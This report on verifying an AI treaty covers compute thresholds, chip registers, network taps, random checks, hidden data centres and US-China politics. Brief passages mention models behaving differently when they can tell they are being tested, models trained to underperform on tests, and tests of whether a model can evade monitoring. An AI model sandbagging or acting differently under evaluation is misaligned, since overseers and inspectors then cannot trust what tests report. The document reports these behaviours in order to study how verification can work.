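A treaty would also have to define what counts as training. Developers usually first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for this later training, because a state could otherwise make an existing model much more capable without a large new training run.

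Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another problem. Training the distilled model can take little compute because much of the compute needed already went into training the stronger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation of progress for this reason.

Companies could also relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define work that makes AI more capable, so that governments could limit the compute used for it. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies reframed what they were doing. The simplest definition that meets their requirements counts everything an AI company does, but it would also restrict safety research. They chose a narrower one and accepted that it would sometimes count harmless work.

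The term "operation" also needs defining, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says that halving the precision usually doubles the speed, but increases it 4.4-fold on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Two runs with the same number of FLOP can therefore need very different amounts of hardware.

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to count than operations, because an inspector can walk through a building and compare the machines with the owner's list. The count shows how much computing the site could do, regardless of what its owner says it has done.

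Capacity limits and training limits do not always match. Scher and colleagues allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40 per cent use, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup>, where monitoring is supposed to start. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban but does little to enforce the monitoring rule. Miotti and colleagues' speed limit is very cautious by comparison, since hardware running at that limit would need almost eight years to reach the amount of training they ban.

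A chip count can mislead because chips have many uses. A cloud company that serves millions of customers and a laboratory that trains a dangerous model may own the same number, and inspection based on capacity would treat them alike. A developer could also evade a site-by-site count by splitting a training run across several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have the capacity of one site with 10,000, and improved methods of training over slow connections make it easier to combine them. An inspectorate would have to count the chips that each owner and each state controls, as well as those at each site.

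### How often would inspectors have to come?

The IAEA's timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn material into a bomb. The AI equivalent might be the time a site needs to complete a training run of a given size.

The calculation below is an illustration, and no treaty or proposal uses it. It assumes that governments are concerned about training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Ten thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and complete such a run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

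| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days |

Inspectors could visit the smallest of these sites every three months, because a secret run that began the day after one visit would be less than a third complete by the next. Monthly visits to the middle site would be too infrequent, because a run could start after one visit and finish before the next. If inspectors came every two weeks, they would find such a run about half complete. At the largest site, no practical schedule of visits would work, so the inspectorate would need continuous monitoring.

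Timely detection probably matters more for AI than for plutonium. If inspectors discover a plutonium theft late, a government may still be able to recover the material. A finished AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy to another country in hours.

At the largest sites, inspectors would also have to account for fairly small shares of capacity. Someone who diverted a tenth of a 100,000-chip site would have 10,000 chips and could finish in 29 days, while the other 90,000 were used for ordinary work.

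### The same result for less compute

Unlike a significant quantity, which rests on physics that does not change, an AI threshold becomes outdated quickly. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a later model can match an earlier one with less training.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP next year would match the capability of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run today.

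| H100-equivalents at the site | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 12 hours | 2 hours |

A site with 1,000 chips would go from needing a visit every few months to needing almost constant attention, even if it installed no new chips. In just under four years, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would be enough, which 16 chips can perform in 18 days.

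The later columns are too uncertain to treat as a forecast. The estimate is based on how capability rose with compute in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and it ranges across them from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year. Ho and colleagues get about ninefold when they compare the most efficient models instead of the most capable. They also assume that progress is equally fast for small and large runs, which may be wrong. If large runs have gained most, a 16-chip cluster will not catch up so soon.

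Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that almost all the evidence implies a reduction of several times a year, possibly ten times or more, but warns that the statistical assumptions are doubtful. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher rate, though a commenter there thinks it is too high. The sixfold figure is reasonable for planning, provided the plan would still work if the figure were wrong.

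AI developers supplied direct evidence in December 2026. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published measurements of the company's models, including unreleased ones, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP bans in two of the four proposals would have allowed all of those training runs, each of which used less than a tenth of that limit.

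Kaplan goes further, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and says a developer might in future stay at the front of the field without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run. California and New York both use that number to decide which models their AI safety laws cover.

To backslashN, the disclosure looked like very bad news for international agreements that depend on checking compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. "Most" also leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. That is fair, but it does not solve the problem with a fixed threshold. If the strongest models of 2026 needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as Nesov guesses for one of them, a sixfold reduction would mean that the same result took only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a year later.

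The disclosure is less of a problem for a measure based on chip counts. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A laboratory that never makes a record-breaking run may still need an enormous number of chips to develop methods that make such a run unnecessary. A state's total capacity is therefore probably a better basis for its tier than the size of its largest declared run.

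### Testing what a model can do

Governments care about compute only because of what it produces, so an inspectorate might test the models directly. Ho and colleagues' scale shows how it could turn many tests into one number. Each model has a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

The slope α shows how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit better should score 73 per cent, and a model three units better should score 95 per cent. The formula makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests to link them.

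A treaty could set its tiers on such a scale, and better algorithms would not make the tiers outdated. But a single number can obscure a model's most dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on an image-based one. A model unusually good at designing pathogens could likewise have an unremarkable average. Inspectors would need separate tests for the abilities that governments fear.

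Those tests are getting harder to write. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, raises the problem in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One difficulty is that tests favour tasks a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes judgement, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). High marks in programming and mathematics may therefore overstate how well a model would do in open-ended research.

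A government could also cheat by submitting a weaker version of its model or training it to do badly on tests. Even an honest developer's model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Of four recent Claude models that Anthropic audited for misbehaviour, the strongest showed the most awareness of being tested, according to 机器之心.

Serious testing needs far more access than a chip count does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let the evaluators see confidential evidence and publish their main conclusions. To avoid helping competitors, however, it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the published report, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic had invited these evaluators, who came from its own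 country. Foreign inspectors would alarm a company more, and foreign governments would be less willing to accept a report with the evidence missing.

Capability tests also come late, because by the time a model is ready for testing, its owner can already copy it. A developer knows a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, earlier, before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

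Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than its GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but a higher score on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. A developer can also make its loss look worse at almost no cost by changing some technical settings, because customers do not pay for a good loss. To make a model do worse in capability tests, a developer would usually have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

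That last argument applies to companies but not to a military laboratory with no customers, which could hold back its best model and lose nothing.

### Changing the thresholds

If a fixed threshold goes out of date, the treaty can lower it on a schedule. Governments would agree on the rate once instead of renegotiating it every year. Requiring each state's consent to a change can cause long delays, as it has in the IAEA's replacement of its original small quantities protocol. Scher and colleagues would let a small number of governments approve changes after their agreement takes effect. That would be quick, but the United States, China and any governments those two admitted would be imposing new duties on the states left out.

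A schedule for lowering the threshold depends on an accurate estimate of progress. Suppose a treaty divides its threshold by six every year. If the true rate is threefold, the threshold will be eight times too low after three years, and inspectors will be visiting many harmless laboratories. If the true rate is tenfold, the threshold will be nearly five times too high. At the extremes of Ho and colleagues' range, it would be 216 times too low or almost 580 times too high over the same period.

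Capability tests could correct these errors, even if they are too slow and intrusive to use at every site. Each year, the inspectorate could test models whose training compute it knows, find the smallest training run that produced a worrying ability, and set the threshold some way below it. It could test some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, without any company's permission because anyone can download them. However, outsiders can often only estimate how much compute was used to train these models. The inspectorate would also lower the threshold too late if the best secret models were well ahead of the public ones.

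Test results could also show that progress had suddenly sped up and the schedule needed an early revision. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations that had no speed-up. The IAEA aims for a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. Such an alarm could reasonably prompt a review, but it should not automatically move states into a higher tier.

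Kaplan proposes something similar for companies, combining loss as an early warning with capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a measure of how a company divides its compute between different kinds of work. It also describes plans to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff. Kaplan also supports a pause between finishing a model and using it for further research. In a treaty, such a pause would give inspectors time to test, which partly answers the complaint that tests come too late. For now, both the pause and the evaluators' access depend on the company's consent.

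Lowering a threshold brings in more people who have done nothing new. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for American rules to start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>26</sup>. If progress is sixfold a year, that tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months. Still, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill with the lower number because it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including start-ups. In a treaty, the equivalent complaint would come from middle-sized states that moved up a tier each year without buying any new chips.

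Lowering the threshold would also give the inspectorate more to do. An estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres of all kinds that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. For comparison, the IAEA visited about 1,380 places in 2024. Undeclared sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents are also much harder to find, so each cut in the threshold extends the rules to more activity that inspectors may never see.

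## What would inspectors do at each level of AI capability, and what would they miss?

Once a treaty has sorted data centres into tiers, it has to state what inspectors may do in each tier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists as many as a hundred possible measures. Koopmanschap and Barten divide such measures among three tasks: making sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding undeclared chips. The eight proposals they compared concentrate on known chips.

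### A ladder of inspection

The levels below combine measures from several proposals. The site sizes are illustrative and based roughly on how long a site would need to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which falls from months at 1,000 chips to days at 100,000. Sites at each level would also have the duties of all lower levels, and groups of 16 chips or fewer would have no duties.

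| H100-equivalents at the site | Main measure | What it can prove | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 16 | Registration and regular reports | How many declared chips are where | The location and size of the site |
| More than 1,000 | Remote monitoring of power and networks | Whether the chips are running, and roughly how hard | How busy the owner is |
| More than 10,000 | Visits and checks of declared training runs | That the work matches its description | Possibly training code, data and models |
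| More than 100,000 | Resident inspectors and continuous monitoring | That nobody moves chips or bypasses the instruments | The site's layout, staff and security |

### Registering chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives governments 120 days to register every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists each group's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and how they are connected. Governments must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. They may destroy broken chips only under supervision.

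Inspectors could check the register by sampling, as the IAEA does with containers of plutonium, but a short visit can expose only a large diversion. Suppose a site lists 10,000 chips and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing. By the IAEA's formula, they need to look for only 23 randomly chosen chips from the list. To have the same chance of noticing that 16 are missing, they would have to look for about 1,340.

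A register cannot show what the owner does with the chips or whether the list is complete. It also reveals how much computing capacity a company has, which competitors would like to know, and where that capacity is, which an enemy would like to know. Keeping the register confidential protects companies better than it protects states, because the draft treaty's technical body must pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments.

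### Watching power and network traffic

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts at full load. If its owner reports that half the chips are off but the meter shows nine megawatts, inspectors would need an explanation. But power readings alone are weak evidence of whether busy chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

A site's network connections help inspectors tell whether it can train a large model or only run one. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. The draft treaty would let its technical body restrict the connections between chips, so that a site could serve users but not train a large model. These limits will work less well as developers learn to train over slow connections.

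Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves a site without reading it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A tap computes a hash, a short code that identifies the data. Anyone with the data can compute the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. The inspectors keep the hashes while the company keeps the data, so the inspectors will notice if the company later changes its records.

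Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the cables inside a site is much harder because they carry far more data.

### Checking declared work

Under the draft treaty, a developer needs permission for any training run large enough to be monitored but too small to be banned. The developer must first show the technical body its training code and data and estimate how many operations the run will take. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing. The inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training. These requirements would expose nearly everything a developer wants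 to protect.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, describes how inspectors could check the work while the data stay in the building:

1. Network taps send hashes of all the traffic to the inspectors, while the company stores the data and describes what they were for.
2. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, perhaps long afterwards.
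3. The company puts the matching data into an isolated group of computers on its own site.
4. At least three separate computer systems, one for each side and one for a third party, check the data against the hashes and rerun the work.
5. If the systems agree, the inspectors learn whether the sample followed the rules and almost nothing else.

If a tenth of a site's jobs are forbidden and the company has described them falsely, 44 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one. If only one job in a thousand is forbidden, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a long secret training run than an occasional forbidden job.

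A company might also hide forbidden results inside permitted traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes testing how well randomly chosen outputs can be predicted from the permitted work. The more predictable an output is, the less hidden information it can contain.

A failed check could mean cheating, but Cankaya points out that faulty hardware or software could also cause one. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat always blame the equipment. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even one false alarm per million checks would mean several investigations daily. Governments would have to agree beforehand how to investigate failed checks.

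### Living at the largest sites

A site with 100,000 chips could finish a large training run between visits, so inspectors would have to stay there. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Much of the inspectors' work at an AI site would be guarding the instruments, because taps are useless if someone can run a cable around them. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch. Inspectors of different backgrounds would also watch one another. Inspectors would learn a great deal about the site's security, even if they never saw any code.

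Few sites could have resident inspectors. Placing two at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would take 670 to 2,650 people, while the IAEA has a few hundred inspectors worldwide. Many of those data centres do little AI work, but staff would still be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to automate most of its checks even if secrecy were no concern.

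### Who would face the most inspection?

The four main designs agree on many of the tools but not on how to divide the burden.

| Design | Who faces inspection | How much |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Continuous verification on site, with methods that vary by site |
| MIRI's working paper (2026) | Data centres that the parties agree to cover | Records of all outside traffic, and checks on a random sample |
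| Oxford Martin report (2025) | Small data centres as well as large ones | Mostly automated checks, with details left to negotiators |
| Alva Myrdal Centre's scheme (2026) | Everyone remotely, and the top tier in person | Monitoring, routine visits to the top tier, and extra visits when something looks wrong |

MIRI's draft treaty would send inspectors to the largest groups of chips first, but it barely tiers the duties. Groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would follow within two years. Owners of fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to larger monitored sites and use them remotely, so inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

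The draft treaty lets inspection methods vary. A data centre that once trained the most advanced models might receive closer monitoring, while an intelligence agency's data centre might have more automatic instruments and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that this could look unfair. Rivals would also get the least physical access to the places they most want to see, much as the NPT keeps inspectors out of military plants.

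*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. It therefore proposes rules for small sites too. Under its plan, the parties would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre to check one another's work. Companies would have to send encrypted data to this centre, whereas Cankaya's system keeps even encrypted data inside the inspected site.

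Of the four schemes, the Alva Myrdal Centre's comes closest to a ladder of inspection levels. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, as well as readings that operators provide voluntarily. Inspectors would visit a site if these data looked odd or a member government asked, and would routinely visit sites in the top tier. The threshold for the top tier is still an open question.

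The designs also differ on challenge inspections. In the centre's scheme, unusual computing activity would trigger one automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Governments' reluctance to do so has left the OPCW's power to hold challenge inspections unused for almost thirty years. But a badly set trigger would waste inspectors' time and anger innocent states. MIRI's draft treaty gives inspectors access within 24 hours and allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. However, the United States and China must both approve each one, so either could block an inspection of itself, which no single state can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

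### What inspectors could use now

Inspectors could start counting chips soon after governments let them in. Cameras, seals, electricity meters and satellite images already exist, and Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspections could begin immediately. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work contrasts these low-tech visits with high-tech tracking as ways to locate chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power, and how much of it is used for training, among the things outsiders can verify now or soon.

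Proving what the chips did is harder. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing inside data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. The parts are at different stages:

- **Network taps** are already in commercial use. Frankfurt's stock exchange, for example, has 60 devices that capture and time-stamp its traffic. Engineers still have to build and attack a version that two hostile governments could both rely on.
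- **Confidential computing**, a feature of some leading AI chips, lets a chip process data without showing them to the other party. Its resistance to a determined state is uncertain.
- **New security features inside chips** would take years to design and spread. Harack and colleagues think that equipment outside the chip could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs**, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could eventually replace the isolated computers in Cankaya's system. Cankaya does not consider them ready.

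Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could install within weeks or months for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. That timetable looks optimistic, because several parts still need research and nobody has tested the whole system against a skilled attacker. Governments could sign a treaty on chip counts now, but a treaty that depended on proving how companies used their chips would need testing first.

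### What carries over from the IAEA

Some of the tools need no treaty. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and considered whether each would be technically possible, which institutions and political support it would need, and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three examples in detail.

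| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A shared collection of news, research papers, patents and chip shipping data | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and test results | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

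The IAEA's database collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard them. An independent group could build something similar for AI without asking any government or company for access. Developers already publish some safety information about their models, so Krawec thinks they might be persuaded to publish more. The hardware list gets a low rating mainly because no organisation has the power to demand it.

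The ratings measure how easily someone could get started with a tool, not how much a treaty would need it. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a register of chip locations, which is close to Krawec's lowest-rated example. The public database would mainly help inspectors find gaps in that register, just as public data helps the IAEA check states' declarations.

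### The chips nobody can place

Every step of the ladder depends on inspectors knowing where a site is. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty is most likely to fail at finding hidden sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, which covers only large, visible data centres. In it, Epoch AI located sites with 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Nobody can rule out from public information that those chips are in secret data centres, but the gap does not prove that they are.

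Size largely determines what satellites can find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 can fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection falls sharply below that size. They cannot rule out that a government actively concealing its sites could hide some with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

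The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, in which a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four sites are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller data centres. Scher and colleagues similarly think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, that it is unclear how easy those with 1,000 are, and that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

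### When small sites stop being harmless

This blind spot matters little if a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need most of a year to train a dangerous model. Light duties at the lowest capability level are safe only while small sites cannot match what large ones can do.

Better algorithms weaken that condition by reducing the computing needed for a given result. Linking small sites also weakens it, because 625 groups of 16 chips would add up to 10,000 chips, while each group alone would be too small to require registration. The draft treaty counts linked groups as one, but inspectors would first have to discover the link.

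Some dangerous work may not require a training run. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not being used for forbidden work, such as research into better AI. A group with a copy of a capable model could run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, so inspection tiers based on site size would put the group near the bottom.

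A treaty could impose the same duties on small sites as on large ones, but there are too many small sites for this to be practical. Tracking chips and checking small sites at random would both cost less.

### Tracking chips and checking at random

Tracking is practical because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered site. Because they would follow every chip individually, tracking would work almost as well for small sites as for large ones. Tracking would expose manufacturers' sales and customers, but no training code or models.

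Tracking does not find the chips that owners already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so sales records will not lead inspectors to all of them. Old chips wear out, but probably too slowly to solve the problem. Suppose a million are hidden and half fail within two years. If the computing needed for a given result fell sixfold a year, the remaining 500,000 could by then do what 18 million could do at the start. Slower progress would reduce that figure, which is one reason the draft treaty also restricts AI research.

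Random checks like the OPCW's would help with small registered sites. Suppose an AI inspectorate visited 500 of 20,000 small sites a year, chosen at random. Someone cheating at one site would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of a visit that year. But if the scheme needed 100 of the sites, inspectors would have a 92 per cent chance of visiting at least one. Random visits are thus most useful against schemes that link many small registered sites. The inspectors would also need stored records of each site's past work, since the cheating might have stopped before they arrived.

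Neither remedy covers old chips at unregistered sites. Inspectors would depend on intelligence, challenge inspections and whistleblowers to find those. MIRI's draft treaty, unlike the NPT, offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. Tracking could at least stop the hidden stock from growing, but until it starts, factories will keep making chips that inspectors may later have to find.

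## Would the leading AI states accept being inspected most?

The NPT requires the least inspection in the five states with the most dangerous nuclear capability. A treaty that scaled inspection to computing power would do the opposite, placing the heaviest duties on the United States and China. Their diplomats would have to draft a treaty under which inspectors spent most of their time in the United States and China, whereas the treaty that American and Soviet diplomats drafted in the 1960s would mostly send inspectors to other countries.

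Neither government has agreed to AI inspections of any kind. Scher and colleagues want the two to lead the coalition behind their draft treaty. Verification is a central part of the draft because the parties do not trust each other.

### How the tiers would fall on the two countries

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world.

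Suppose a treaty sent inspectors to sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and stationed them permanently at sites with more than 100,000. The table applies this illustrative rule to three possible sizes for Colossus 2. The last column shows how long Horinger would need for a secret training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Colossus 2 | Horinger | Inspection at Colossus 2 | Inspection at Horinger | Time Horinger needs |
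|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 35,000 | Resident inspectors | Visits | 8 days |
| 1 million | 70,000 | Resident inspectors | Visits | 4 days |
| 2 million | 140,000 | Resident inspectors | Resident inspectors | 2 days |

Horinger would have resident inspectors only if Colossus 2 had more than about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Below that size, the American operator would have resident foreign inspectors while the Chinese operator would receive only visits, even though Horinger could still finish the run in days. An American government would have trouble defending that at home. It could ask for tiers based on each state's total capacity, which would almost certainly put both countries in the top tier. China would have reason to prefer counting by site.

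China's advantage under a site rule would not last long. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, then in about 18 months Horinger could do what Colossus 2 can do today, without new chips. A treaty that lowered its thresholds at the same rate would move Horinger into the top tier within that time.

### What each would learn and expose

The United States would learn from inspection how many advanced chips China has. Epoch AI has attributed 1.1 million to China without tracing their owners. To declare its chips honestly, China would have to include smuggled ones, which would show American officials how well their export controls were working. China may not want to reveal that. The register would also give the location of every large data centre, and both countries' armed forces would regard it as a target list.

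China would probably learn more from inspecting American sites than the United States would from inspecting Chinese ones. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is many years behind in building its own chips and the systems around them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, an inspector who took a training method back to China would weaken American security as well as reduce a company's profits.

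Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China's leaders see AI as a risk to the ruling party's security as well as to international security. Records of what Chinese data centres do could therefore be politically sensitive even if they contained no military secrets.

Engineers propose to reduce these fears by letting inspectors check only a narrow statement. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, from the newsletter amodo, suggests that companies withhold their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customer data and unrelated details of their buildings. Dong supports a similar idea in China, writing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on Tsinghua University's website, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing weights or data. But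 Cankaya does not consider such proofs ready for checking whole data centres. MIRI suggests that an AI system could classify a site's work without leaking secrets, but both governments would then have to trust it.

It is unclear whether better verification tools would do much to change governments' minds. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya thinks that talk of an inevitable arms race partly reflects the lack of robust verification, but reports no consensus on how much a working system would affect decisions. The nuclear record gives reason for doubt. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979 without on-site inspection, even though counting missiles on site needed no new technology.

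### The offer to exchange warnings

So far, the two governments have negotiated over a much more modest measure, notifying each other of AI incidents that might affect national security. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls.

An episode that spring shows why a warning might matter. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that American forces came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that AI had written at least part of the report.

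President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

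Neither government has explained how the channel will work. In October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and the spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

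Lonergan stresses that the arrangement includes no verification or enforcement. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to make rivals more transparent to each other. This is the weakest kind of reporting duty. Both countries formally have the same duty, but each decides which incidents to report. The country with the more advanced models will probably have more incidents, so it has more to lose by being candid.

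Bessent expected the dialogue to go a little further. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agreed tests would help any later inspectorate, because inspectors from two countries cannot compare results if they use different tests.

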